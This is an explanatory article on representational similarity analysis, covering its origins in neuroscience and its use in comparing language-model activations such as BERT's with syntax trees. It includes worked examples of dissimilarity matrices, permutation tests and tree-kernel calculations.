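# Representational similarity analysis for comparing neural networks with symbolic linguistic structure

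## What it means to look for grammar inside a neural network

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that deal with the same set of items. The analyst measures how similar each pair of items is in one system, does the same in the other, and checks whether the two sets of measurements agree. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini set out the method in neuroscience in 2008 to connect brain recordings with behaviour and with computational models. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) used it to compare neural networks with syntax trees, the diagrams linguists draw to show how the words of a sentence fit together.

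The comparison is interesting because language models are not explicitly taught grammar. A model learns by predicting words in plain text, with no labels for nouns or clauses, yet it may come to organise sentences internally along grammatical lines. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on this question for Transformers, the network design behind the dominant language models, and concluded that these models encode a nontrivial amount of syntax. It also found that the evidence leans heavily on BERT, a Google model from 2018, which supplies 30% of the results in the review's database, or 58% with its variants included. BERT is old by the standards of 2026, and findings about it may not hold for its successors, but it is a convenient example because it is small and well documented.

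### From a sentence to activation vectors

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input, here a word or a sentence. BERT produces many of them, even for a short sentence. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Each token then receives a starting vector, which is the sum of three learned vectors representing the token itself, its position, and which of two input sentences it belongs to (BERT can take a pair). At this point the vector for *flight* contains no information about the words around it.

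The starting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token's vector into a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the sentence, then applies some further arithmetic. The network computes new weights for each input. After one layer, the vector for *flight* already depends on its neighbours. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. If each word in *I prefer a morning flight* is a single token, the sentence has seven tokens, including the two special ones that BERT adds at the start and end. The larger model therefore produces 7 × 24 = 168 activation vectors, or about 172,000 numbers.

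Researchers usually examine each layer separately because different layers encode different information. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that BERT builds small units, such as subject noun phrases, in its lower layers and the structure of the whole sentence in higher layers. A claim that BERT represents syntax is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

### One vector for a whole sentence

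A syntax tree describes a whole sentence, but each of the vectors just described represents a single token. To compare the two, the analyst normally needs a sentence vector, which is one vector that represents the whole sentence. There are several ways to compute one, and they give different results.

Every BERT input begins with a special classification token, CLS, whose vector is a built-in candidate for representing the whole input. Devlin and colleagues used its final vector this way when they adapted, or fine-tuned, BERT for classification tasks. They noted in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. Chrupała and Alishahi nevertheless used the CLS vector from each layer of a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned. This does not invalidate their results, but a low score might reflect their choice of vector, since the syntax could be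 encoded in the vectors of the ordinary words.

The other common approach is pooling, which combines the token vectors arithmetically. Mean pooling averages them, and max pooling keeps the largest value at each coordinate. The choice of approach can matter. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built sentence encoders from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, in this case in both directions. They used the LSTM's last state as the sentence vector in one version and max pooling in another, and trained both to translate English into French. A classifier then correctly predicted the depth of a sentence's syntax tree (one of eight values) 42.4% of the time from the last-state vector and 51.7% of the time from the max-pooled vector.

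Which vector should represent a sentence is again an open question for newer models, because most of them read only from left to right. The vector for *I* contains nothing about the later word *flight*, and only the last token has access to the full sentence. That is why the last token's vector is the most common choice for these models, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025). But it may not be the best choice. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that last-token vectors got sharply worse at a sentence-similarity task as the input grew longer, while mean-pooled vectors did not. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 pooling strategies, including one that averages only the content words, so the field has not settled on a standard.

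### Two ways to draw the same sentence

Linguists draw syntax trees in two main styles. A constituency tree shows how words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. A group that behaves as a unit is a constituent. For example, *a morning flight* can appear where *it* could, but *prefer a* cannot. The tree below, turned on its side, is the one Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give for the example sentence in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*.

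```
S (sentence)
├─ NP (noun phrase)
│  └─ Pronoun: I
└─ VP (verb phrase)
   ├─ Verb: prefer
   └─ NP
      ├─ Determiner: a
      └─ Nominal
         ├─ Nominal
         │  └─ Noun: morning
         └─ Noun: flight
```

This tree has eleven labelled nodes above five words. Each branching follows a rule of the grammar, for instance that a sentence may consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

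A dependency tree consists of the words themselves, without phrases, joined by labelled links that run from a head to the word depending on it. One word, usually the main verb, is the root. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) analyses a slightly longer version of the sentence, and applying its labels to the short one gives the following tree.

```
prefer (root)
├─ subject (nsubj): I
└─ direct object (dobj): flight
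   ├─ determiner (det): a
   └─ nominal modifier (nmod): morning
```

The two trees group words in largely the same way, but they make different information explicit. The dependency tree labels *I* as the subject of *prefer*, which a reader of the constituency tree has to infer from the position of the noun phrase. Only the constituency tree has a node for the phrase *prefer a morning flight*.

A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with their syntax trees. Its makers generally run a parser (a program that assigns trees) over the text and have linguists correct the output by hand (Jurafsky and Martin). Chrupała and Alishahi took their English sentences from the English Web Treebank, which contains hand-annotated constituency trees for text from weblogs, newsgroups, email, reviews and question-and-answer sites. For dependency trees, the main resource is Universal Dependencies, a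 community project that applies one set of guidelines across languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) reported that it covered 90 languages, and *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026) reports 319 treebanks in 179 languages.

Treebank trees depend on annotation choices that could have been made differently. The Penn Treebank, for example, uses very flat trees, so it needs about 4,500 different rules for verb phrases alone, including separate rules for a verb followed by one, two, three or four prepositional phrases. Two sentences that seem nearly identical to a reader can therefore fall under different rules, which matters when measuring how similar their trees are. A poor match between a network and a treebank could also reflect the annotation scheme as much as the network.

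### Reading a tree out of a vector

Suppose the larger BERT model gives a vector of 1,024 numbers for *I prefer a morning flight*, and the treebank gives the eleven-node tree. We can't directly measure how well they match, because subtracting a tree from a vector, or correlating the two, is meaningless. The tree's parts have names, but nothing marks the vector's 317th number as having to do with verb phrases or anything else. Working out what each coordinate does in one network wouldn't help either, because a second network trained from a different random start will generally spread the same information over its coordinates differently.

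Researchers usually look for grammar in a neural network with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from the network's activation vectors. Some papers call it a probing classifier or a diagnostic model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes the network's representation of an input *x* at layer *l* as f_l(x). The probe *g* maps f_l(x) to a prediction of some property *z*, such as a part of speech. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained.

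Tree depth makes a good example because it is a single number: the length of the longest path from the root down to a word. In the constituency tree above that path runs from S to *morning* and takes six steps. To probe for depth by linear regression, a researcher collects the sentence vectors **h** for a few thousand sentences with known trees, and looks for weights **w** and a constant *b* such that

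predicted depth = **w** · **h** + *b* = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + *b*

comes as close as possible to the true depths, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. The researcher then applies the same weights to sentences the probe has never seen. If the predictions correlate well with the true depths, then depth is present in the vectors in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Such an experiment has to control for sentence length, because long sentences tend to have deep trees and a probe could do well by reading off length. Conneau and colleagues therefore chose sentences in which length and depth were nearly unrelated, and had the classifier choose among eight depths, from 5 to 12. A classifier that saw only the length got 18.1%, practically the same as the 17.9% from always guessing the most frequent class. Averages of word vectors, which ignore word order, reached 37.1%,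 which makes it hard to equate success on this task with knowledge of hierarchy. Conneau and colleagues suspected that word vectors carry information about parts of speech and other abstract features, which in turn hint at the structure.

Depth is also only a small part of a tree. Many different trees have depth six, so a network could encode depth perfectly without encoding which words form a phrase. Predicting the entire tree is much harder for a probe because there are so many possible trees. Five words allow 14 different trees even if every branching is two-way and the nodes have no labels, and twenty words allow more than 1.7 billion. No classifier can have one output for each, so the probe would have to assemble the tree from pieces that fit together, which would make it a parser. Chrupała and Alishahi worried that the probe could then end up no simpler than the network under study.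 If a powerful parser produces good trees from the network's vectors, some of the grammar may well have come from the parser.

Researchers have kept probes simple by having them predict pieces of a tree. Conneau and colleagues also predicted the sequence of phrases directly below the S node. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues introduced "edge probing", in which a classifier predicts the relation between two stretches of a sentence, one pair at a time. Both methods still train a classifier on labelled examples, so researchers can still dispute how much of the result the probe has learned for itself.

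RSA compares vectors with trees without translating one into the other. For example, *I prefer a morning flight* and *She wants an evening meal* have the same tree once the words are blanked out, while *The flight that I prefer leaves in the morning* has a quite different tree, although it shares most of its vocabulary with the first sentence. If the network's vector for the first sentence is nearer to the vector for the second, the vectors match the trees on this triple; if it is nearer to the vector for the third, the vectors reflect words or topic instead. Repeating the comparison over all pairs in a large set of sentences shows how far the two arrangements agree overall. This requires one distance measure for vectors and another for trees, but never a distance between a vector and a tree. The arrangements that RSA compares, as captured by the pairwise distances between items, are called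 representational geometries.

### Why a network that has learned nothing still scores

With both approaches, a good score does not by itself show that the network has learned any grammar. The remedy is to run the same analysis on an untrained control, which is the same network with random weights, to see what score the architecture and the input produce without learning.

A network with random weights usually scores far above zero, because the weights scramble the input without destroying it. Sentences with the same words still get related vectors, and a probe can learn to undo much of the scrambling. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) links this to reservoir computing, an older engineering technique that leaves a network random and trains only the part that reads from it.

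The effect can be large. Chrupała and Alishahi ran arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)-(3+7)) through an LSTM with random weights and fitted a regression to predict the depth of each expression's tree. Predicted and true depth correlated at 0.80. Deeper expressions tend to be longer and to end in more closing brackets, and the random network probably passes these cues along. Conneau and colleagues controlled for length, and their untrained max-pooling encoder still scored 46.2% on tree depth, higher than three of its seven trained counterparts. One of those three, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 41.6%.

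"Untrained" can mean different things, however. Conneau and colleagues randomised the encoder but fed it word vectors already trained on a large body of text, so part of that 46.2% depends on learning. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compares partly and fully random versions of a multilingual BERT. Probes for grammatical features of words reached 90.4% accuracy on the trained model, 73.5% when only the layers were random, and 67.0% when the whole model was random, against 41.0% for always guessing the most common answer. The fully random model therefore achieved about half of the trained model's lead over guessing. It seems to owe this mostly to word identity, which a probe can detect and associate with the right label.

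RSA needs an untrained network as a control just as much, even though it trains no probe that could extract structure from random activations. A random network may well represent sentences of similar length or wording similarly, and sentences of similar length often have similar trees. Before training, the network's RSA score against the trees can be well above or below zero. A trained network's raw score therefore means little until it is compared with the untrained score. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one can also mislead. Chrupała and Alishahi point out that a regression may extract the same property from random and trained activations in completely different ways, in which case the subtraction can cancel out something the network learned.

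## How representational similarity analysis works and where it came from

Neuroscientists developed RSA because their different kinds of data had no common units. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, describes relating brain activity, behaviour and computational models as a fundamental challenge for the field. A functional MRI (fMRI) scan gives one activity level per voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons, while an electrode can record a single neuron. A computational model has artificial units, and a behavioural experiment produces judgements or reaction times. There is no obvious way to match voxels to the model's units, and the same problem arises between two recording methods, two people or two species.

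One way to compare two systems is to learn a mapping from the units of one to the units of the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that such mappings can be hard to establish and generally need a separate set of data. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed instead to describe each system by a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how differently the system represents each pair of items. (Neuroscientists call it a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM.) The rows and columns stand for the items, such as pictures, sounds or sentences, so two systems that have processed the same items have tables of the same size, whatever the systems consist of. An analyst can then correlate the tables cell by cell. The matrix captures which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down (Kriegeskorte, 2009, *Relating Population-Code Representations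 between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*).

### Earlier work on similarity

The underlying idea was nearly forty years old by then. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar the shapes of American states were, in one condition from outlines and in another from names alone. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, so people's memories of the shapes had preserved the relations among them. Shepard and Chipman called this kind of correspondence a second-order isomorphism, meaning that relations among representations match relations among objects. For example, the representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a taste. The representation does not have to resemble its object, as it would in a first-order isomorphism, where the mental representation of a square would itself be somehow square.

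Shimon Edelman and his colleagues brought similarity analysis to brain scans in 1998. They showed people computer renderings of animals and vehicles. According to Kriegeskorte and Kievit, both the activity patterns in the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area, and people's similarity judgements reflected these categories.

The closest forerunner of the work on language models is a 2000 paper on artificial networks by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, which addressed a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that the content of a mental state is its position in a space of activations, and Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that this gives no way to say when two different networks have the same content. Laakso and Cottrell replied that distances between positions can be compared across networks even when the positions themselves cannot. They trained small networks to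 categorise the same items, computed the distances between each network's activation vectors, and correlated these distances across networks. Networks that had learned the task arranged the items similarly, even when they had different numbers of units and received the input in different encodings.

In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini added a general framework for testing hypotheses, with statistical tests, to the existing practice of correlating distances. Kriegeskorte says in his review that many earlier studies had used similarity analysis mainly to explore data. The 2008 paper had over 3,300 citations by the time of *The topology of representational geometry* (2025).

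### The same pictures in human and monkey brains

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), an influential application from the same year, studied the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The stimuli were 92 pictures of isolated objects, including faces, body parts, and natural and artificial things. Two monkeys saw each picture for 105 milliseconds while experimenters recorded from 674 neurons, one at a time. Each neuron's response was its average firing rate over a 140-millisecond window. Four people saw the same pictures for 300 milliseconds each in an fMRI scanner, and the analysis used the 316 voxels that had responded most strongly to objects in separate data.

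Each picture had a vector of 674 firing rates for the monkeys and a vector of 316 voxel responses for each person. Neurons could not be matched one to one across species, since even two members of the same species have different numbers of neurons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues instead computed a dissimilarity matrix for each species, covering all 4,186 pairs of the 92 pictures, and correlated the two matrices. The correlation was r = 0.49, and none of 10,000 random reassignments of the picture labels gave one as high.

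Both matrices separated animate from inanimate objects and placed faces especially close together. Agreement between the species on these coarse categories alone could have produced a sizeable correlation, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues repeated the calculation within categories. The correlation was 0.51 among animate objects, 0.20 among inanimate ones and 0.66 among images of humans, which showed that the agreement extended to finer distinctions. It disappeared within human faces (−0.05), although the test included only 12 faces and had little power. The two pictures represented most differently in the two species were an eggplant and the back of a human head, which were also the only two that the human participants described as ambiguous.

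In the same study, Kriegeskorte and colleagues correlated the human inferior temporal matrix with one from early visual cortex, which processes simpler features of an image. They got r = 0.38, not far below the correlation between the two species, although early visual cortex hardly distinguished animate from inanimate objects. They attributed the correlation to similarities in shape, which both regions reflected. Two representations can therefore get a moderately high RSA score even if they differ on the main distinction in one of them.

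### The calculation step by step

Suppose a network produces activation vectors **h**₁, …, **h**ₙ for *n* sentences. The analyst chooses a distance *d* and fills in the matrix

D_ij = d(**h**_i, **h**_j)

for every pair of sentences *i* and *j*. Three distances are common, and they ignore different things.

| Distance | Formula | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √ Σ_k (h_ik − h_jk)² | Rotating all the vectors together; adding one fixed vector to all of them |
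| Cosine | 1 − (**h**_i · **h**_j) / (‖**h**_i‖ ‖**h**_j‖) | Rotating all the vectors together; lengthening or shortening any vector |
| Correlation | 1 − r(**h**_i, **h**_j) | Lengthening or shortening any vector; adding the same number to all its coordinates |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. Correlation distance is 1 minus Pearson's *r* across their coordinates, which equals the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its coordinates. It is 0 for vectors with the same pattern, 1 for uncorrelated vectors and 2 for vectors with exactly opposite patterns.

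The distances are closely related. If two vectors both have length 1, their squared Euclidean distance is

‖**h**_i − **h**_j‖² = ‖**h**_i‖² + ‖**h**_j‖² − 2 **h**_i · **h**_j = 2(1 − **h**_i · **h**_j),

which is twice their cosine distance. The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance is therefore largely a choice about whether the lengths of the vectors should count. Neuroscientists have often used correlation distance, which disregards the overall level of activity in a region, because other analyses already study that level (Kriegeskorte and Kievit make this point). An analyst of language models cannot simply borrow the justification, since the mean of a network's coordinates has no comparable standing.

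The analyst then builds a second matrix for the same sentences from another source, such as a different network, a brain scan or a set of trees. Each matrix is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal because every item is at distance zero from itself. The analyst keeps only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, known as the upper triangle, because the entries below repeat them and the shared zeros would inflate the correlation. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of remaining entries. Using similarities in both matrices gives the same score if each dissimilarity is 1 minus the similarity.

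The lists are usually correlated with Pearson's *r* or Spearman's ρ. Pearson's *r* measures how close their relationship is to a straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's *r* computed on the ranks, so it depends only on whether the lists put the pairs in the same order. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommended rank correlations for comparing brains with models because there is seldom a reason to expect a straight line. The same caution applies to trees, since a linguist may be confident that one pair of trees is more alike than another without believing that it is exactly twice as alike.

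### What the matrix keeps and what it discards

A Euclidean matrix is unaffected by some of the differences in coordinates that separate training runs produce. Suppose a second network's vectors are the first network's vectors after a rotation *Q* and a shift **b**, so that each **h**_i becomes Q**h**_i + **b**. The distance between two of them is

‖(Q**h**_i + **b**) − (Q**h**_j + **b**)‖ = ‖Q(**h**_i − **h**_j)‖ = ‖**h**_i − **h**_j‖.

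If one network's representations are a shifted and rotated copy of another's, the Euclidean distances between them are the same in both networks. The shift cancels when one representation is subtracted from another, and rotation doesn't change the length of the difference. Reflecting the representations or reordering their coordinates also preserves these distances. The two networks therefore have identical dissimilarity matrices, even if no single coordinate means the same thing in both.

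Multiplying all the vectors by the same factor multiplies every distance in the matrix by that factor, which does not change the correlation. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* (2025) illustrates this with the street layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. São Paulo is far larger, but the difference in size does not by itself mean that the layouts differ.

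Stretching the vectors along a single direction can change the RSA score a great deal, because coordinates with a large spread dominate the distances. For example, if three sentences have the vectors (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), the first is at distance 3 from the second and 4 from the third. Doubling the first coordinate moves the second sentence to (6, 0), so the third is now nearer to the first. This loses no information, since halving the coordinate restores the original vectors. A linear probe can compensate by halving its weight on that coordinate, so its best predictions stay the same. A property can therefore be fully present in a network's activations but have little effect on RSA if it is encoded in a direction along which the vectors hardly vary.

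Adding one vector to all the activation vectors changes the angles between them, and therefore their cosine distances. Correlation distance generally changes under rotation, because it subtracts each vector's mean over the coordinates, and rotation alters that mean. RSA therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates when it uses Euclidean or cosine distance, but it does when it uses correlation distance, which is unaffected by reordering the coordinates but not by rotating them.

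### An example with four sentences

Consider the following sentences.

1. *I prefer a morning flight.*
2. *She wants a meal.*
3. *The flight that I prefer leaves in the morning.*
4. *The guests who wanted a meal have left.*

Four sentences give six pairs. The dissimilarities below are made up to keep the arithmetic short. Calculating real dissimilarities between trees requires a rule for comparing two trees, such as a tree kernel, which counts the fragments they share.

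| Pair | Neural dissimilarity | Tree dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The neural column has a mean of 0.417 and the tree column a mean of 0.467. Subtracting the means, multiplying the two columns row by row and adding up the products gives 0.293. The squared deviations add up to 0.268 for the neural column and 0.333 for the tree column. Pearson's correlation is therefore

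r = 0.293 / √(0.268 × 0.333) = 0.98.

Spearman's ρ is 1 because both columns rank the pairs in the same order, from sentences 1 and 2 (most alike) to sentences 2 and 4 (least alike).

These correlations are very high, but they come from only four sentences. The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply, because it assumes independent observations, and each sentence affects three of the six entries. If the network produced an odd vector for sentence 4, half the table would change.

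A permutation test deals with this by shuffling the sentences instead of the entries. The analyst reassigns the labels 1 to 4 in one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation. Swapping sentences 1 and 3 in the tree matrix changes the tree column to 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7, and the correlation falls to 0.14. Swapping sentences 1 and 2 instead only reduces it to 0.91, because they have similar distances to sentences 3 and 4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 labellings, including the original. None of the other 23 reaches the original correlation of 0.98, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

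No result from four sentences, even a perfect match, could have a p-value below 1/24. Shuffling the six entries freely would give 720 arrangements and an apparent p-value of 1/720, which is thirty times too small. The limit soon stops mattering as sentences are added, since six sentences have 720 labellings. For large sets, analysts draw a random sample of labellings, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did with their 92 pictures.

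A small p-value means that the matrices match better than one would expect if the labels were arbitrary. It doesn't identify the property behind the match, and a permutation test doesn't establish that the result would hold for other sentences. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also used a bootstrap to estimate how much a result would vary with a different set of items. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing items, with some items repeated and others left out.

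### Testing a stated hypothesis

An analyst can also write the second matrix by hand, without using a measurement or a trained system. This is called a hypothesis matrix, and it contains the dissimilarities we would expect if one stated factor determined the geometry. Kriegeskorte's example is a categorical model, which predicts similar activity patterns for items in the same category and dissimilar patterns for items in different ones. The analyst doesn't have to specify how the brain or network would compute the categories.

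In the example above, sentences 3 and 4 contain relative clauses (*that I prefer* and *who wanted a meal*) and sentences 1 and 2 do not. Under the hypothesis that relative clauses determine the geometry, pairs 1–2 and 3–4 have a dissimilarity of 0 and the other four pairs have a dissimilarity of 1. These values have a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the neural column. But sentences 3 and 4 are also longer than sentences 1 and 2. A hypothesis matrix of length differences (1, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 1 words, in the order of the table) correlates with the neural column at 0.72. The network might be responding to grammar, length or both, and telling these apart would require a larger set of sentences in which grammar and length vary separately.

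Simple hypotheses also raise a technical problem, because their matrices contain many tied values. Nili and colleagues found that the usual correlations, including Pearson's and Spearman's, can favour a simplified model with ties over the true model. They recommended Kendall's τ_A, which checks whether each pair of entries is in the same order in both matrices. Six entries make 15 pairs. The tree column agrees with the neural column on all 15, so τ_A is 1. The relative-clause hypothesis orders 8 pairs correctly and ties the other 7, so τ_A is 8/15, or 0.53, whereas Spearman's ρ is 0.83.

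The ties also affect the permutation test. Swapping sentences 3 and 4 leaves the relative-clause matrix unchanged, and 8 of the 24 labellings reproduce it. The smallest possible p-value for this hypothesis is therefore 8/24, or one third.

Tyler, Cheung and colleagues used RSA with hypothesis matrices to study syntax in *Syntactic computations in the language network* (2013), six years before Chrupała and Alishahi's paper on language models. They played people spoken sentences containing an ambiguous phrase such as *landing planes*, which can refer to planes that are landing or to the act of landing them. The next word was a verb that resolved the ambiguity, and the listeners judged whether it was an acceptable continuation. During the task, the researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record the magnetic fields produced by the listeners' neural activity from moment to moment.

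Tyler and colleagues built some matrices from the grammatical properties of the words and others from the ambiguity of the phrase, and compared them with activity in two regions of the left hemisphere. Activity in the posterior middle temporal gyrus matched the word-property matrices first, and activity in the inferior frontal gyrus matched the ambiguity matrices later. They concluded that the temporal region supplies information about the words and that the frontal region uses it to resolve the ambiguity. The timing fits this account but can't establish that information passed between the regions. The matrices described particular grammatical properties rather than whole syntax trees, so the study left open whether activity in either region reflects the full structure of a sentence.

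### From brains to language models

Researchers studying neural networks for language began using RSA in the late 2010s. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, applied it to two networks that had to invent a way to communicate. The sender saw two images and sent a symbol to indicate one of them, and the receiver had to pick out the right image. The networks succeeded after training, which might suggest that their symbols stood for concepts, such as kinds of animal or tool.

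Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the two networks' internal representations of the images with each other and with the original input. The networks' representations aligned almost perfectly with each other but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the pictures. The networks could even play the game successfully with images of random noise. They had presumably settled on using low-level visual properties to tell two images apart. If Bouchacourt and Baroni had measured only the agreement between the networks, they could easily have mistaken it for a shared understanding of the objects.

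In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) used RSA to measure how much language models rely on earlier text. They compared a model with itself under different conditions, a variant they called representational stability analysis. The model processed the words of a story several times, first with no context, then with the preceding words of the sentence, and then with earlier sentences as well. For each amount of context, the researchers computed the cosine similarities between the vectors for different words. They then used Pearson's correlation to compare these similarities across amounts of context. A high correlation means that the extra context left the pattern of similarities largely unchanged.

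Two of the models, GoogleLM and ELMo, were two-layer LSTMs. Their first layer was less sensitive to context than their second, and context beyond about three sentences made little difference. BERT's representations kept changing at a roughly constant rate as more context was added, and, unlike in the LSTMs, its first layer was more sensitive than its last. Abnar and colleagues were not surprised that BERT was so sensitive overall, since each of its layers draws on the whole input, but they could only speculate about why its last layer was less sensitive.

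They treated sensitivity to context as an imperfect sign of deep linguistic processing, a broad category that covers anything beyond looking up the current word. A representation may change with context because the model tracks a long-distance grammatical dependency, or because it encodes that the story is about flying. The analysis can therefore show that a layer uses context without establishing that it uses syntax.

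Abnar and colleagues also compared models with one another. BERT's geometry was closer to those of the two LSTMs than to that of the Universal Sentence Encoder, although the Universal Sentence Encoder is a Transformer like BERT. They suggested that the training task was responsible, because BERT and the LSTMs were trained to predict words, while the Universal Sentence Encoder was trained on other tasks. This explanation remains a guess because the comparison covered so few models, which also differed in their training data.

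Finally, they compared the models with brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one word every half second. The correlations between models and brains were low throughout, whereas the brains of different readers correlated with each other at about 0.55 on average. The LSTMs matched the brains best, and their lower layers matched better than their upper ones. For some models, including the last layer of BERT, giving the model more context made the match worse. Abnar and colleagues suggested that the models may have been poor at combining information across sentences, or that the scans may not have contained such information.

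The result for the layers seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Jain and Huth (2018) that the higher layers of an LSTM were better at predicting activity in brain regions associated with higher-level language functions. Abnar and colleagues acknowledged the discrepancy. The two studies used different texts and brain regions, but the difference in method may also have contributed. Jain and Huth fitted a regression from the network's activations to each voxel, and a regression can give a large weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary. RSA compares the distances between activations without reweighting any direction, so information in such a direction would have contributed very little to the scores that Abnar and colleagues reported.

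## Scoring the match between activations and syntax trees

An analyst can compare a network with whole syntax trees, instead of the particular grammatical properties that Tyler and colleagues tested, by using a rule that scores how similar any two trees are. RSA requires nothing else for this comparison, because the trees and the activations can have different similarity measures.

Chrupała and Alishahi took their measure of similarity between trees from parsing research. Collins and Duffy (2001) introduced the tree kernel in *Convolution Kernels for Natural Language* to help a program choose the best tree for a sentence from up to 100 candidates. They therefore judged the kernel by whether it improved parsing, so it may not match a linguist's sense of which sentences have similar structures.

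### Counting shared fragments

A tree fragment is a connected part of a tree that contains more than one node and includes either all of a node's children or none of them. The noun phrase *the guest*, which consists of a determiner (D) and a noun (N), has six fragments. Four start at the NP node: the bare rule NP → D N, and the same rule with *the*, *guest*, or both words filled in. The other two are the determiner with its word and the noun with its word. An NP with only the determiner below it is not a fragment, because it contains only half of the rule NP → D N.

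The kernel of two trees *a* and *b* is the dot product of their fragment counts. If h_i(a) is the number of times fragment *i* occurs in *a*, then

K(a, b) = Σ_i h_i(a) h_i(b).

Nobody could list all the fragments of a long sentence, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Collins and Duffy showed that the listing is unnecessary. The same total comes from going through every pair of nodes, one from each tree, and adding up C(n, m), the number of shared fragments that start at node *n* in one tree and node *m* in the other:

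K(a, b) = Σ_n Σ_m C(n, m).

C(n, m) has three cases.

- If the rules at *n* and *m* differ, C(n, m) = 0.
- If the rules are the same and the nodes stand directly above words, C(n, m) = λ.
- If the rules are the same and the nodes stand higher up, C(n, m) = λ × (1 + C(n₁, m₁)) × (1 + C(n₂, m₂)) × …, with one factor for each pair of corresponding children.

The discount λ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. At λ = 1 it has no effect, and C(n, m) is a plain count. The third case works because a shared fragment can do one of two things at each child: stop at the child's label, which is one possibility, or continue with any of the C fragments that the two children share. The choices at different children are independent, so their numbers multiply. (Chrupała and Alishahi's text describes the double sum as running over tree fragments, but it runs over nodes, as in Collins and Duffy's derivation.)

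### Two trees worked by hand

The trees below belong to *The guest left* and *The guest ordered a meal*. An X replaces each word, so that only structure counts.

```
a. The guest left            b. The guest ordered a meal

S                            S
├─ NP                        ├─ NP
│  ├─ D: X                   │  ├─ D: X
│  └─ N: X                   │  └─ N: X
└─ VP                        └─ VP
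   └─ V: X                      ├─ V: X
                                └─ NP
                                   ├─ D: X
                                   └─ N: X
```

With λ = 1, the calculation starts at the bottom of the trees. The determiner in *a* matches both determiners in *b*, which contributes 2. The nouns also contribute 2, and the verbs contribute 1. The noun phrase in *a* has the same rule as both noun phrases in *b*, and each match contributes (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4, for a total of 8. The verb phrases contribute nothing because the rule is VP → V in *a* and VP → V NP in *b*. At the top, both trees have the rule S → NP VP, which contributes (1 + 4) × (1 + 0) = 5, where the 4 comes from the noun phrases and the 0 from the verb phrases. The table shows these values and the ones for comparing each tree with itself.

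| Nodes compared | *a* with *b* | *a* with *a* | *b* with *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| N | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NP | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| VP | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| S | 5 | 15 | 55 |
| Total K | 18 | 24 | 90 |

The raw totals depend heavily on size. Tree *b* would score higher than *a* against most other trees simply because it has more fragments to match. Collins and Duffy therefore suggested dividing by the geometric mean of the two self-comparisons:

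K′(a, b) = K(a, b) / √(K(a, a) K(b, b)) = 18 / √(24 × 90) = 0.39.

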